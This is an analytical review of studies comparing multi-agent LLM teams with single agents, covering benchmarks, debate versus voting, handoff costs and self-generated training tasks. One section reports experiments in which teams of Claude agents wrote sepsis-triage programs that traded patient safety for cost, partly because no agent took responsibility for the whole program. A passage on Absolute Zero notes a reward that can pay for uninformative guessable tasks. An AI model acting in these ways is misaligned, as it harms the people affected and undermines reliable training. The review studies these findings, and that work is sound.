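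On PlanCraft, the teams did much worse than a single agent even though they had more compute, which makes their losses more convincing.

### Do tools make teamwork harder?

Kim and colleagues conclude that teams do worse on tool-heavy tasks. They reason that if agents split a fixed budget and use part of it for messages, each has less left for working out which tool to use and how.

The evidence for this is weak. Only Workbench has more than seven tools (it has 16), and the decentralized team gained 5.6% there. The largest losses were on PlanCraft, which has four.

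The claim rests mainly on a regression, an equation fitted to the results of all 260 configurations. One of its terms multiplies the number of tools by a structure's efficiency, which is its success rate divided by its relative number of turns. Single agents are the most efficient, at 0.466, compared with 0.463 / 3.85 ≈ 0.120 for centralized teams. The term's coefficient is negative (−0.096), which Kim and colleagues interpret as a penalty for teams. Taken literally, though, it means that efficient structures do relatively worse as the number of tools rises, which would favour teams. Kim and colleagues themselves recommend a decentralized team for a task with 16 tools. The coefficient is also no longer statistically significant once the analysis allows for the similarity of results from the same benchmark (p = 0.205).

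### The 45% ceiling

There is a simple reason to expect less from teamwork when a single agent already does well. Suppose a team rescues 20% of the tasks that one agent would fail, but spoils 25% of those it would solve. If the agent alone succeeds with probability $p$, switching to the team changes the success rate by

$$0.20(1-p) - 0.25p = 0.20 - 0.45p$$

This is positive only when $p$ is below about 0.44. At $p = 0.2$ the team gains 11 percentage points, and at $p = 0.8$ it loses 16.

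In Kim and colleagues' regression, the effect of adding agents is $0.040 - 0.236P$, where $P$ is the single agent's score in standard deviations from the average. This effect reaches zero at $P \approx 0.17$, which they convert to a threshold score of about 45%. However, the estimate of 0.040 is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.074 to 0.155. Across that interval, the threshold ranges from 0.3 standard deviations below the average to 0.7 above it. The made-up example also suggests that the threshold should vary by task, since it depends on how often a team rescues or spoils a result.

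The software-repair results fit the general pattern. GPT-5 nano, a small model, solved 5% of the tasks alone and 35% in a centralized team. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 70% to 55%, and Claude Sonnet 4 from 70% to 50%. Across the two benchmarks the researchers added in 2026, the 45% rule correctly separated gains from losses in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. But they used only 20 tasks from each, so each score has a margin of error of around 20 percentage points. A model that got lucky when working alone would have a high score and then seem to do worse in a team, even if teamwork made no difference.

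Kim and colleagues call the ceiling their most robust result, and a July 2026 version in *Nature Machine Intelligence* is titled *Capable Language Models Can Outgrow the Benefits of Collaboration*. But when they allowed for the similarity of results within each benchmark, the term for the ceiling was no longer significant (p = 0.105). The strongest term that remained significant was the single agent's score alone, which only shows that teams tend to do well where single agents do well. A related term also remained significant (p = 0.030) and suggests that structures that spread errors do more harm where the single agent is strong.

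The ceiling is plausible, but 45% is a rough figure, and the average results on Workbench and Terminal-Bench don't fit it. On Workbench, a decentralized team improved on a single agent that scored 62.9%. On Terminal-Bench, three of the four kinds of team did worse than a single agent that scored 34.4%.

### How errors spread

Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralized teams 4.4 times. These figures cannot be ratios of task failure rates, because a single agent failed 53.4% of the tasks in the study's main comparison, and a team that failed every task would have a failure rate only 1.87 times as high.

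The study contains two different measures. The task-level factor is the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's. Independent teams failed 63.0% of the time, so their factor is

$$A_{\text{task}} = \frac{0.630}{0.534} \approx 1.18$$

Kim and colleagues give a typical range of 1.1 to 1.3. The figures of 17.2 and 4.4 are trace-level factors, which estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause, based on the tokens in agents' transcripts. The trace-level factor is 7.8 for decentralized teams and 5.1 for hybrid teams.

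Both measures are worst for independent teams, where nobody compares the agents' answers. A lead agent can catch some errors before they reach the final answer. In centralized teams, the rate of errors from forgetting an earlier fact was 8.3%, compared with 15.8–25.2% for single agents. Contradictions were also less common. But more communication channels created new errors. Coordination failures, such as misunderstood messages or two agents taking the same job, occurred at a rate of 1.8% in centralized teams and 12.4% in hybrid ones.

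The trace-level factor did not by itself help predict success once the regression included the other measures (p = 0.658). Centralized teams also did worst of all on Terminal-Bench, despite their central checking.

### Predicting the right structure

The full regression has 20 parameters and a cross-validated R² of 0.373, meaning it explains about 37% of the variation in success among configurations left out of the fitting. A four-parameter version based on the model's general capability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360, so the coordination measures add almost nothing. Kim and colleagues also gave each structure one value each for overhead, efficiency and error spread, and used those values on every benchmark. This makes it hard to separate the effect of, say, overhead from anything else that distinguishes a hybrid team from a centralized one.

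As a more practical test, Kim and colleagues used the equation to pick the best of the five structures. They report that it did so for 87% of the configurations they left out, compared with 20% for guessing. However, they left out individual configurations, so they had fitted the equation to other results from the same benchmarks. They had also reported 87% in January 2026 for an earlier version with 180 configurations, so the figure may not reflect the two new benchmarks.

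The equation did badly on web browsing with three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. It predicted that a hybrid team would be best for all three, but centralized and decentralized teams tied for first place with GPT-5.2, a decentralized team was best with Gemini 3 Pro, and a centralized team was best with Gemini 3 Flash. Each model scored 3 to 14 percentage points higher in its best team than alone, which suggests that teams can still help newer models on tasks they find hard.

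A developer can probably rely more on the examples than on the equation. The crafting example fits Anthropic's warning about tasks with many dependencies, and the finance example shows the kind of task where a team of agents is worth trying.

### How many agents, and which ones?

Most of the teams had three working agents. With two Gemini models, Kim and colleagues also tried teams of up to nine. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the weaker of the two as a single agent, did best with seven agents. In a centralized team, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained less and less from each agent added beyond five.

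The comparison also included web-browsing teams that mixed strong and weak models. Centralized teams did slightly better with a weak lead agent and strong subagents, the reverse of the arrangement in Anthropic's Research. With Claude, for example, they scored 42% this way and 37% with a strong lead and weak subagents. A five-point difference on 100 tasks could easily be chance, but teams with strong subagents did better in all three model families.

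Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) had teams of 1 to 32 agents build web applications, such as an online shop or a library system. They found that tokens per agent were lowest at around eight agents, which they call the optimum. Their title, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, refers to Fred Brooks's book about why adding programmers to a software project can slow it down.

But tokens per agent is a poor measure of efficiency. If one agent uses 100,000 tokens and a team of eight uses 400,000, the average falls to 50,000 per agent while the user pays four times as much. Splitting a fixed amount of work among more agents lowers the average even when it saves no tokens overall. In the experiments, total token use kept rising with team size, and the search for the optimum left out how well the applications worked.

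Wu, Liang and Hu did measure quality when they compared their own design, a coordinator with specialists, with the coding agent Claude Code. On five applications, the multi-agent team completed 85.7% of the required functions and Claude Code completed 82.0%. The team used nearly the same number of tokens but took about a third longer. With only five applications, the difference in completion rates is weak evidence that the team is better.

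Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* describes experiments in which two agents share a programming job. According to the senior author, Diyi Yang, the best coding agents lose nearly half their capability when they work in pairs. The SWE-bench losses in Kim and colleagues' study were much smaller, perhaps because fixing one bug doesn't require combining two separately written pieces of code.

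### Fourteen ways for a team to fail

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, looked at what goes wrong inside teams. Six experts studied transcripts from seven multi-agent systems on more than 200 tasks, and the researchers sorted the failures into 14 types in three groups:

- Specification problems, where an agent ignores the requirements of the task, for example, or repeats steps that it has already finished.
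- Misalignment between agents. An agent may keep useful information to itself, ignore what another agent told it, or guess instead of asking about an unclear instruction. Yan's Flappy Bird team, with its Super Mario scenery, would belong here.
- Failures of verification and termination, where an agent stops too early or approves a wrong result.

A single agent can also ignore instructions or stop early, as many did on *MCP-Atlas*, so finding these failures in a team doesn't prove that teamwork caused them. But team design does make a difference. Cemri and colleagues changed how the agents in one system, ChatDev, work together, which raised its success rate by 9.4%.

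*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same taxonomy to a different kind of agent, using three models. Wrongly approving a result was the failure type that most clearly distinguished failed runs from successful ones.

The taxonomy comes from systems whose agents share a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studied agents that keep their information private, as agents working for different companies would. Some of the 14 failure types disappear in that setting, but new ones arise, such as an agent never finding out that another agent has the ability the team needs.

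Better models may not fix these problems on their own. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, eight models played a game in which they were instructed to help other agents and lost nothing by doing so. The more capable models did not reliably cooperate more.

### Diffusion of responsibility

A team can fail even if every agent does its own part well, because nobody checks the whole. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, studied this with teams of one project manager and eight coders, all using the same Claude model. The manager split the job into eight parts, one for each coder.

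In one experiment, the job is to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs \$4,000, discharging one costs \$500, and a missed case is fatal. The instructions ask for a program that catches at least 95% of cases and costs no more than \$1,000 per patient on average. Of the 100 test patients, 28 have sepsis. Even a program that treated 27 of them and nobody else would cost

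$$\frac{27 \times 4000 + 73 \times 500}{100} = \$1{,}445$$

per patient. The agents can't meet both goals, so they have to choose which one to sacrifice.

Teams sacrificed safety more often than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's programs caught a share of cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's did. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and about 1 point for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The order changed on another task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, where Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models' gaps ranged from 12 to 17. A developer therefore can't predict a team's behaviour from tests of the single agent or from the team's behaviour on one other task.

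Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, psychologists' term for people's tendency to do less in an emergency when others are present. A coding agent assigned one part of the sepsis program may never run the finished version. If it does, and sees that the program misses patients, it may leave the problem to another agent.

To test this explanation, the researchers had another Claude model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the whole program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Across the five models, single agents caught about 24 percentage points more cases than teams. After adjusting for these three behaviours, the difference fell to 4 points. The behaviours would account for 84% of the gap, but the researchers didn't assign them at random, so something else could have caused both the behaviours and the results.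 On the news recommender, the behaviours accounted for only 16% of the gap by the same calculation.

The researchers tried a group chat, having coders review each other's work, and having the manager approve every part, with and without instructions to look for safety problems. None of these obvious remedies worked reliably. Kim and colleagues credit lead agents with catching errors, and this team was already centralized under a manager. But a lead agent that approves eight parts one at a time can still miss a failure of the whole program.

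In the best remedy, the manager wrote a document setting out the safety requirements for the whole system and made one coder the safety lead, with permission to edit any file. This raised the share of sepsis cases caught by 32 percentage points over ordinary teams, slightly more than the single agent's advantage over them. The safety lead alone added 26 points and the document alone 15. The combination also helped on the news recommender, but with Claude Opus 4.6 the team was still 8 points behind the single agent.

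The remedies mostly made teams give safety more weight against cost. These gains don't mean the teams became better at diagnosing sepsis, since a program can catch every case by treating every patient. All the models were from Anthropic. A coder responsible for the whole program might also catch ordinary bugs between the parts, but Srinivasan and colleagues didn't measure that.

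## Several agents against one at equal compute

Anthropic's multi-agent system, with its 90.2% gain, used far more tokens than a single agent, and the centralized teams in Kim and colleagues' comparison probably did too. Most compute-matched comparisons use questions with short answers, where a simple alternative to using several agents is to ask one model several times and take the most common answer.

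### Debate and voting

In multi-agent debate, which Du and colleagues introduced in 2023, several copies of a model first answer a question separately. Each copy then reads the others' answers and reasoning and writes a new answer. After a few rounds, a vote usually decides the final answer. In self-consistency, one model answers the question several times, with some randomness in its choice of words, and the most common answer wins without any discussion.

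Suppose a question has two possible answers and a model picks the right one 70% of the time. The majority of five independent attempts is then right 84% of the time. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 32% of the time. Real gains are usually smaller, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes.

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared debate with voting, using five copies of a small model, either Qwen2.5-7B or Llama 3.1 8B, on seven sets of questions. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) averaged the results over both models. A single attempt scored 67.0%, debate scored 71.5% and a five-sample vote scored 74.7%. Debate scored 4.5 points above a single attempt, but about 3 points below a vote on the agents' answers from before the debate.

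Nearly all of that difference comes from the two maths sets, where voting beat debate by about 11 points. On the other five sets the two methods were level. The worst case for debate was Qwen on arithmetic, which scored 81% alone, 99% with voting and 76% after two rounds of debate. A third round lowered the score to 67%, so some agents must have given up correct answers.

Choi and colleagues explain the general pattern with a model in which agents treat each other's answers as votes. Suppose an agent gives the right answer a weight of 3 and a wrong one a weight of 2, so it answers correctly 60% of the time. It then reads five answers, including its own, and each adds 1 to the matching weight. On average three of the five are right, so the weights become 6 and 4, which still gives 60%. In the model, discussion changes individual agents' minds without improving their average accuracy.

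This model leaves out the main reason to expect debate to work, which is that a good argument might be more persuasive than a bad one. Changing the procedure to give correct answers more influence did improve debate, but in practice this requires some way to tell which answers are correct.

### What a debate costs

A debate uses extra tokens because the agents read each other's answers. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi calculates how many independent samples one could buy for the same number of tokens. Suppose $K$ agents take part in $T$ rounds, counting their first answers as round one. They make $KT$ calls to the model, and from the second round on, each agent also reads $K-1$ answers. If $r$ is the answer's share of the tokens in a single sample, the debate costs as much as

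$$k = KT + (T-1)K(K-1)r$$

samples. With five agents, two rounds, and prompts as long as the answers ($r = 0.5$), this gives

$$k = 5 \times 2 + 1 \times 5 \times 4 \times 0.5 = 20$$

With ten agents it would be 65. The debates in *Debate or Vote* had two rounds of discussion after the first answers, so $T = 3$. With the same $r$, each debate used as much compute as 35 samples but still did worse than a vote over five samples.

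The formula probably overstates the difference in money, since at least half of these extra tokens are input, which providers usually charge less for than output. If a cheaper baseline does as well as debate, then debate isn't worth the extra money. But showing that debate is worth its cost requires comparing it with a baseline that costs at least as much.

### An audit of nine studies

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi applied this rule to 516 team configurations from nine published studies. Studies often compare a team with a single greedy pass, meaning one attempt in which the model always picks the most likely next token. In five of the nine studies, the same team could be compared with both a greedy pass and a sampled baseline such as a vote. Teams beat the greedy pass in 123 of these comparisons, but in 53 of those the gain disappeared or became a loss against the sampled baseline.

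Only about 15 of the 53 gains were clearly larger than random variation to begin with, so voting did not overturn 53 solid results. The other 70 don't prove the value of teamwork either, because many of the sampled baselines used less compute than the teams.

Across all the comparisons with sampled or budget-matched baselines, teams scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average. However, six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so the average is weak evidence of how often teams help in general. Voting also requires answers that a program can compare, so it wouldn't work for five market reports. A fairer baseline in that case would be one extra call that reads all five and writes the final version.

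*PACE* includes a new experiment with Llama 3.1 8B on 250 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Debate scored 56.7% using about 19,600 tokens per question, while a vote over 16 samples scored 58.1% using about 14,000. The difference in accuracy could be chance. There was a clearer difference in unanimous wrong answers, which occurred on 16.4% of questions after debate and 2.4% with five independent answers. Agreement after a debate is therefore weak evidence that the answer is right.

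### Why an ideal single agent can't do worse

Voting over independent samples is one way to spend a team's budget on a single model. Another is to let the model think for longer. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, argue that an ideal agent of this kind is at least as good as any team. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $C$ everything the single agent can read, and $M$ the messages that a team's members pass to whoever gives the final answer. The argument has four steps:

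1. The single agent can read all of $C$.
2. The team makes $M$ from $C$, perhaps with some randomness, and bases its answer on $M$.
3. Processing can't add information about $Y$ that $C$ didn't contain. In symbols, $I(Y;C) \ge I(Y;M)$, where $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. This is the data processing inequality.
4. An agent that makes ideal use of $C$ could write the same messages itself and then choose the same answer. Its lowest possible error rate is therefore no higher than the team's.

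For example, suppose the answer is one of four equally likely cities, two of them in France. The documents identify the city, which gives 2 bits of information. If a subagent reads them and reports only that the city is in France, the lead agent has 1 bit and will guess right half the time. A single agent that read the documents could be right every time.

### A test with equal thinking tokens

Tran and Kiela tested this on multi-hop questions, which require combining several facts. The questions came from FRAMES and the four-step part of MuSiQue. They used Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all without tools. Each system had the same limit on thinking tokens, which a model uses to reason before it answers, and teams had to divide theirs among their members.

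There were five kinds of team. In the first, the sequential team, a planner divides the question into steps and each worker passes its result to the next. In the second, agents work on subtasks in parallel. In the third, they take roles such as solver, fact extractor and sceptic. The fourth is a debate between two agents, and the fifth is an ensemble in which a judge picks the best of several independent answers. The table gives average accuracy over both sets of questions and all four models.

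| Thinking tokens | Single agent | Sequential team | Team with roles | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 36.3% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 36.5% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.1% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 39.8% | 40.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 41.7% | 42.0% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.3% | 42.0% |

The single agent did best on average at every budget except the smallest. With 100 tokens, no system could reason usefully, and teams may have had an advantage because each member also writes an answer, which doesn't count toward the budget. From 500 tokens up, debate was 1.4 points behind the single agent on average, and by 10,000 tokens it nearly matched it. The sequential team stayed about 4 points behind, so the evidence against passing work down a chain is stronger than the evidence against teams in general.

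The budgets were limits, and systems often used fewer tokens than allowed. At the 1,000-token limit on MuSiQue, Gemini 2.5 Flash used about half as many thinking tokens alone as in the sequential team. This makes the single agent's wins more impressive, but a team's win might come from extra thinking. At the 5,000-token limit, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 41.9% on MuSiQue alone and 47.0% in a debate. Prompting the single agent to consider several interpretations before answering raised its score to 45.5%, which closed most of the gap.

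The two approaches also solved different questions. With Gemini 2.5 Flash on MuSiQue, the single agent correctly answered 124 questions that the sequential team got wrong, and the team correctly answered 72 that the single agent got wrong. The team considered about twice as many people, places and other entities, which helped it find answers that the single agent missed, but it also drifted from the question more often.

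### Where the argument stops

The inequality concerns information, not the work needed to use it. The number 8,051 contains all the information needed to find its prime factors, 83 and 97, so a message that gives the factors adds no information, but it still saves the reader some work. Tran and Kiela present their argument as being about fixed budgets, but no budget appears in the proof. A single agent could do the same work as a team, but the proof can't show which would get further with 1,000 tokens. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi makes a similar point about debate and voting, and treats the question as one for experiments.

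*Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2025) studies how much work idealised transformers, the type of neural network behind LLMs, must do. On some tasks, a team can finish with a shorter chain of reasoning than a single agent, but only by communicating more. If the amount of communication a task needs stays fixed as the task grows, a single agent can also solve it with a chain of fixed length.

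The second step of the argument fails if subagents can fetch evidence that isn't in $C$. Research's subagents read web pages that the lead agent never sees, so their messages can contain new information. Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, separate the two ways in which a planner can improve. They write its risk of error as

$$V(H) + e(H)$$

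where $H$ is the information it has, $V(H)$ is the lowest risk anyone could achieve with that information, and $e(H)$ is the extra risk from using it badly. In their example, a service centre has room for eleven of its twelve appointments. An outside provider could take the twelfth, but the provider's name is in a record that the planner hasn't read. Having a second agent review the plan may reduce $e(H)$, but only reading another record can reduce $V(H)$. A single agent with access to the records could read them too, so new evidence favours a team only if one agent can't reach it all, or can't read it all in the time or context available.

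Even when agents hold different evidence, they may not share it. In another *PACE* experiment, five copies of Llama 3.1 8B had to choose among four candidates. The criteria they all saw favoured a wrong candidate. Six more criteria favoured the right one, but each agent saw only two of them. Debate found the right candidate 18.2% of the time, which is worse than guessing, while a single agent with all the evidence succeeded 92.5% of the time. All five agents disclosed all their private criteria in only 6% of cases.

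Debate did beat a vote among agents with the same partial evidence, which scored 1.0% with nearly the same number of tokens. But when the researcher replaced the agents' messages with ones about unrelated cases, the score rose to 24.8%. The messages may therefore have helped mainly by making the agents reconsider their first choice. Llama 3.1 8B is a small, old model, and a current one might share evidence much better.

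The remaining premise is that the single agent makes ideal use of $C$. To test what happens when it can't, Tran and Kiela damaged the text given to Qwen3-30B. When they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, the single agent still beat the sequential team. At 70%, the team was clearly better. Masking 70% of the tokens also favoured the team, but deleting them or adding irrelevant sentences did not. Users rarely send text this damaged, but an agent's own history can become hard to use as it gets longer.

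### Long histories and handoffs

Anchan and Sen (2026) model this second problem in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*. A single agent makes more errors as its history grows, which they call the attention tax. A team can give each step to a fresh agent with a short summary, but the summary may leave out something important, which they call the handoff tax.

They measure each step's loss as $-\log(1-\epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is the chance of failure, so that losses add up over a task. Suppose every step adds $k$ tokens to the history, and every token in the context adds $\lambda$ to the loss. At step $t$, a single agent carries $k(t-1)$ tokens from earlier steps, while a fresh agent carries only a summary of $s$ tokens. Each handoff adds a loss of $h$. Over $L$ steps, the team's advantage is

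$$D(L) = \sum_{t=2}^{L}\big[\lambda(k(t-1) - s) - h\big] = (L-1)\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda k L - \lambda s - h\right)$$

Their example is an agent that checks a ledger one transaction at a time, with $k = 400$, $s = 300$, $\lambda = 0.000005$ and $h = 0.02$. The second bracket is then $0.001L - 0.0215$, which is positive for ledgers of 22 or more transactions. One agent does better on shorter ledgers. Giving each agent four or five transactions would be better still, because the team would make fewer handoffs.

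If $\lambda = 0$, the history does no harm, and $D(L) = -(L-1)h$. The team then never wins, which is Tran and Kiela's conclusion.

Anchan and Sen ran the task with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. As the single agent's context grew from under 2,000 tokens to over 36,000, its failure rate per transaction rose from 2.7% to 71%. They measured the handoff tax separately, and calculated that a team whose agents each handled five transactions should start to outperform the single agent at about 10 transactions. On ledgers of 20 transactions, the team succeeded 69% of the time and the single agent 50%. With 50 transactions the figures were 24% and 6%, and with 100 they were 11% and 0%. All six success rates were within 9 percentage points of the calculated ones.

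The shortest ledgers had 20 transactions, so the experiment didn't test whether the single agent wins below 10. The researchers also settled the details of the calculation after finishing the runs, which makes the close match less impressive. Both systems had the same token limit for each step, but the team of agents also wrote handoff notes outside that limit. On the shortest ledgers, the team generated twice as many tokens as the single agent. On the longest, the two generated about the same number, but the single agent read ten times as much as the team.

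The advantage doesn't require a second agent. As Anchan and Sen acknowledge, one agent that wrote itself a note every five transactions and cleared its history would do the same thing. A single Kimi K2.5 agent got most of its swarm's gain on BrowseComp in a similar way.

Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reach a similar formula from information theory in *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?* The gain from a handoff is the amount of earlier history the message leaves out, minus $\beta$ times the useful part of what it leaves out. They interpret $\beta$ as growing with the model's capability, because a stronger model can find the relevant information in a long history and so gains less from a summary.

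To test this, they had models follow the same plan either in one shared context or in separate contexts with short messages. In 18 comparisons with three models, separate contexts helped when the messages kept nearly everything that later steps needed, especially for the weaker models. When messages lost useful information, the gains shrank or turned into losses, especially for the stronger ones. This could help explain why teams in Kim and colleagues' study tended to gain less when the single agent was already good.

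### Do gains grow with longer tasks?

Tang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Importance of Task Complexity in Evaluating LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, prove a theorem that seems to contradict Tran and Kiela. They describe a task by its depth $d$, the number of steps, and its width $w$, the number of different skills each step needs. If an agent applies each skill correctly with probability $q$, it gets a step right with probability $\sigma = q^w$. A single agent completes the task with probability $\sigma^d$. In the team, $N$ agents attempt each step, and a selector picks a correct result with probability $r$ if at least one agent found it. The team's chance of success is then

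$$\big[r\,(1-(1-\sigma)^N)\big]^d$$

When the team does better than the single agent, its relative gain grows without limit as depth increases, and grows but levels off as width increases. With $\sigma = 0.9$, three agents and a perfect selector, the team succeeds at each step 99.9% of the time. Over ten steps, the single agent succeeds 35% of the time and the team 99%.

This depends on a very good selector. With $r = 0.9$, the team gets each step right 89.9% of the time, slightly less often than the single agent, and does worse at every depth. The formula also assumes that the agents fail independently, although copies of one model often make the same mistake. The comparison isn't compute-matched, because it doesn't count the extra compute the team uses to make three attempts at every step.

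The selector must also work after every step. If three agents each attempt all ten steps and the selector sees only their final answers, the chance that at least one is right is

$$1 - (1 - 0.9^{10})^3 \approx 72\%$$

On very long tasks, such a team could be at most three times as likely to succeed as one agent, so its advantage is no longer unlimited. This limit matters because Tang and colleagues tested ordinary debates, in which agents exchange complete answers. Debate helped more on deeper and wider problems, but the single agent used for comparison had only one attempt.

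Checking every step can work very well when the steps are small. Anchan and Sen discuss a system that solved a million-step Towers of Hanoi puzzle without errors. It gave each step to fresh agents, had them vote, and passed on the complete position of the disks, so the handoffs lost almost no information.

The opposite conclusions therefore come from different assumptions about the single agent, the handoffs and the budget:

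| Formal model | Single agent with a long history | Passing on work | Compute | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tran and Kiela | Uses it perfectly | Can lose information, never adds any | No budget in the proof, equal limits in the test | An ideal single agent does at least as well |
| Anchan and Sen | Makes more errors | Has a fixed cost | Equal for each step | A team wins on long tasks if its handoffs cost less than the long history |
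| Tang and colleagues | Is as accurate as ever | Loses nothing | The team gets $N$ attempts at each step | The team's gain grows with depth and width |

### A team designed by hand

In *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested six frameworks that design teams of agents automatically. A vote over five samples usually did better, often at less than a tenth of the cost. Many of the roles in the generated teams were redundant, and some teams amounted to little more than a vote.

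They then wrote a task that should suit a team. The model receives long tables of share prices and a list of investors' trades, and has to work out which investor could first (or last) have reached a given profit. Voting beat the automatic frameworks on this task too. But a team the researchers designed themselves scored 96.5% with GPT-5, compared with 57.0% for voting, and cost about 16% more. One agent read the problem, and then separate agents found the prices and did the calculations for each investor.

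The result fits Anchan and Sen's account, since each calculating agent saw a few prices instead of whole tables. However, an ordinary Python program started the agents and compared their results at the end, and the single model had no such program. The program can't explain the whole result, because GPT-4o scored 22.6% in the same team and 22.1% with voting. Measuring how much the separate contexts contributed would require letting a single GPT-5 agent run code on the same tables.

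## Models that train on tasks they set themselves: Absolute Zero and R-Zero

Search-R1 and ReTool learned from questions and correct answers that people had collected. Good questions take a lot of work to write, and a model can stop learning from them, because the group-relative advantage is zero once every attempt at a question succeeds. Researchers have therefore tried letting models set their own tasks.

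### Keeping the reasoning that worked

STaR, which Zelikman and colleagues introduced in 2022, was an early step toward models that set their own tasks. A model writes out its reasoning for a set of questions and trains on the attempts that reached the correct answer, then the improved model repeats the process. The model writes its own training text, but people still supply the questions and answers.

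STaR checks only the final answer. A model that simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets 1/4, which is correct, so STaR would keep this faulty reasoning and train on it. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, describes later methods that also score the individual steps.

### Absolute Zero

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, removed the human questions too. One model both proposes and solves puzzles about short Python programs. It starts with a single example, a function that returns its input unchanged, and then repeats these steps:

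1. The model looks at a few of its earlier tasks and writes a different one, consisting of a program and an input.
2. Python runs the program. The software discards the task if the program crashes, uses a forbidden package or gives different outputs on two runs. Otherwise, the output goes into the answer key.
3. The software hides part of the task, and the model tries to work out the missing part.
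4. Python checks the model's answer.
5. Reinforcement learning updates the model's weights, using one reward for proposing and another for solving.

Suppose the program adds up the squares of the even numbers in a list, so that the input [1, 2, 3, 4] gives 20. In one kind of puzzle, the model gets the program and the input and has to predict the output, 20. In another, it gets the program and the output and has to find an input that produces it. The answer [2, 4] would also be correct, because the checker runs the program on the model's answer. In the third kind, the model gets a short description and several inputs with their outputs, and has to write the program. The checker tests that program on inputs the model wasn't given.

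### Paying for tasks of the right difficulty

A model that earned rewards just for proposing valid tasks could produce endless trivial ones. Absolute Zero therefore has the model attempt each task several times. If $s$ is the share of attempts that succeed, the reward for proposing the task is

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1 \\ 1 - s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

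With eight attempts at each task, the reward is 0.25 for a task that the model solves six times and 0.75 for one that it solves twice. The reward is zero if the model always or never solves the task.

The formula gives its highest reward, 0.875, to a task that the model solves only once in eight attempts, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty. It can also reward tasks that teach nothing, even though running the code guarantees that their answers are correct. For example, if the answer is the last digit of a calculation far too long for the model, the model can only guess and is right one time in ten. Over eight attempts, this task would receive an average reward of about 0.47, nearly as much as a task that the model can really solve half the time (0.50).

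### Did self-set tasks replace human ones?

Absolute Zero raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, a small coding model, on coding and maths benchmarks from 40.2% to 50.4%. The maths average rose from 23.9% to 39.1%, although all the training tasks were about code. The previous best model of this size, Open-Reasoner-Zero, scored 48.6% after training on 57,000 curated maths questions.

However, Open-Reasoner-Zero started from the ordinary version of Qwen2.5-7B, from which Absolute Zero reached only about 46.8%. Llama 3.1 8B gained 3.2 points with Absolute Zero and 4.5 with training on curated maths questions. Self-set tasks therefore did nearly as well as human ones, without needing any human-written questions. The gains grew with model size, from 5.7 points for a 3-billion-parameter coding model to 13.2 for one with 14 billion.

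The "zero" in the name refers only to this stage of training, because the models had already learned from enormous amounts of human text and code.

### R-Zero

Many questions can't be turned into a Python program. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the program with a vote. It starts with two copies of one model, a challenger and a solver. The challenger writes a maths question, the solver answers it ten times, and the most common answer becomes the label, whether or not it is right.

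If a share $\hat{p}$ of the answers match the label, the challenger's reward is

$$r = \max\left(0,\; 1 - 2\left|\hat{p} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right| - c\right)$$

where $c$ is the share of the batch that consists of similarly worded questions. If seven of the ten answers agree, the first part of the reward is 0.6. If a quarter of the batch resembles the question, this falls to 0.35. A question on which all ten answers agree earns nothing.

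After training the challenger this way, the researchers have it write 8,000 questions. They keep those on which three to seven of the ten answers agree, and train the solver to match the labels. The next round begins with the improved solver.

| | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths average, Qwen3-4B | 42.6% | 48.1% | 48.4% | 49.1% | 46.5% |
| Maths average, Qwen3-8B | 48.6% | 52.4% | 53.2% | 53.6% | – |
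| Correct labels, judged by GPT-4o | – | 79% | 69% | 63% | – |
| Correct labels, judged by Gemini | – | 71.0% | 56.2% | 48.8% | 42.2% |

The label figures are for the 4-billion-parameter model. Some of its improvement carried over to other subjects. Its score on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions from 285 disciplines, rose from 20.9% to 27.6% after three rounds.

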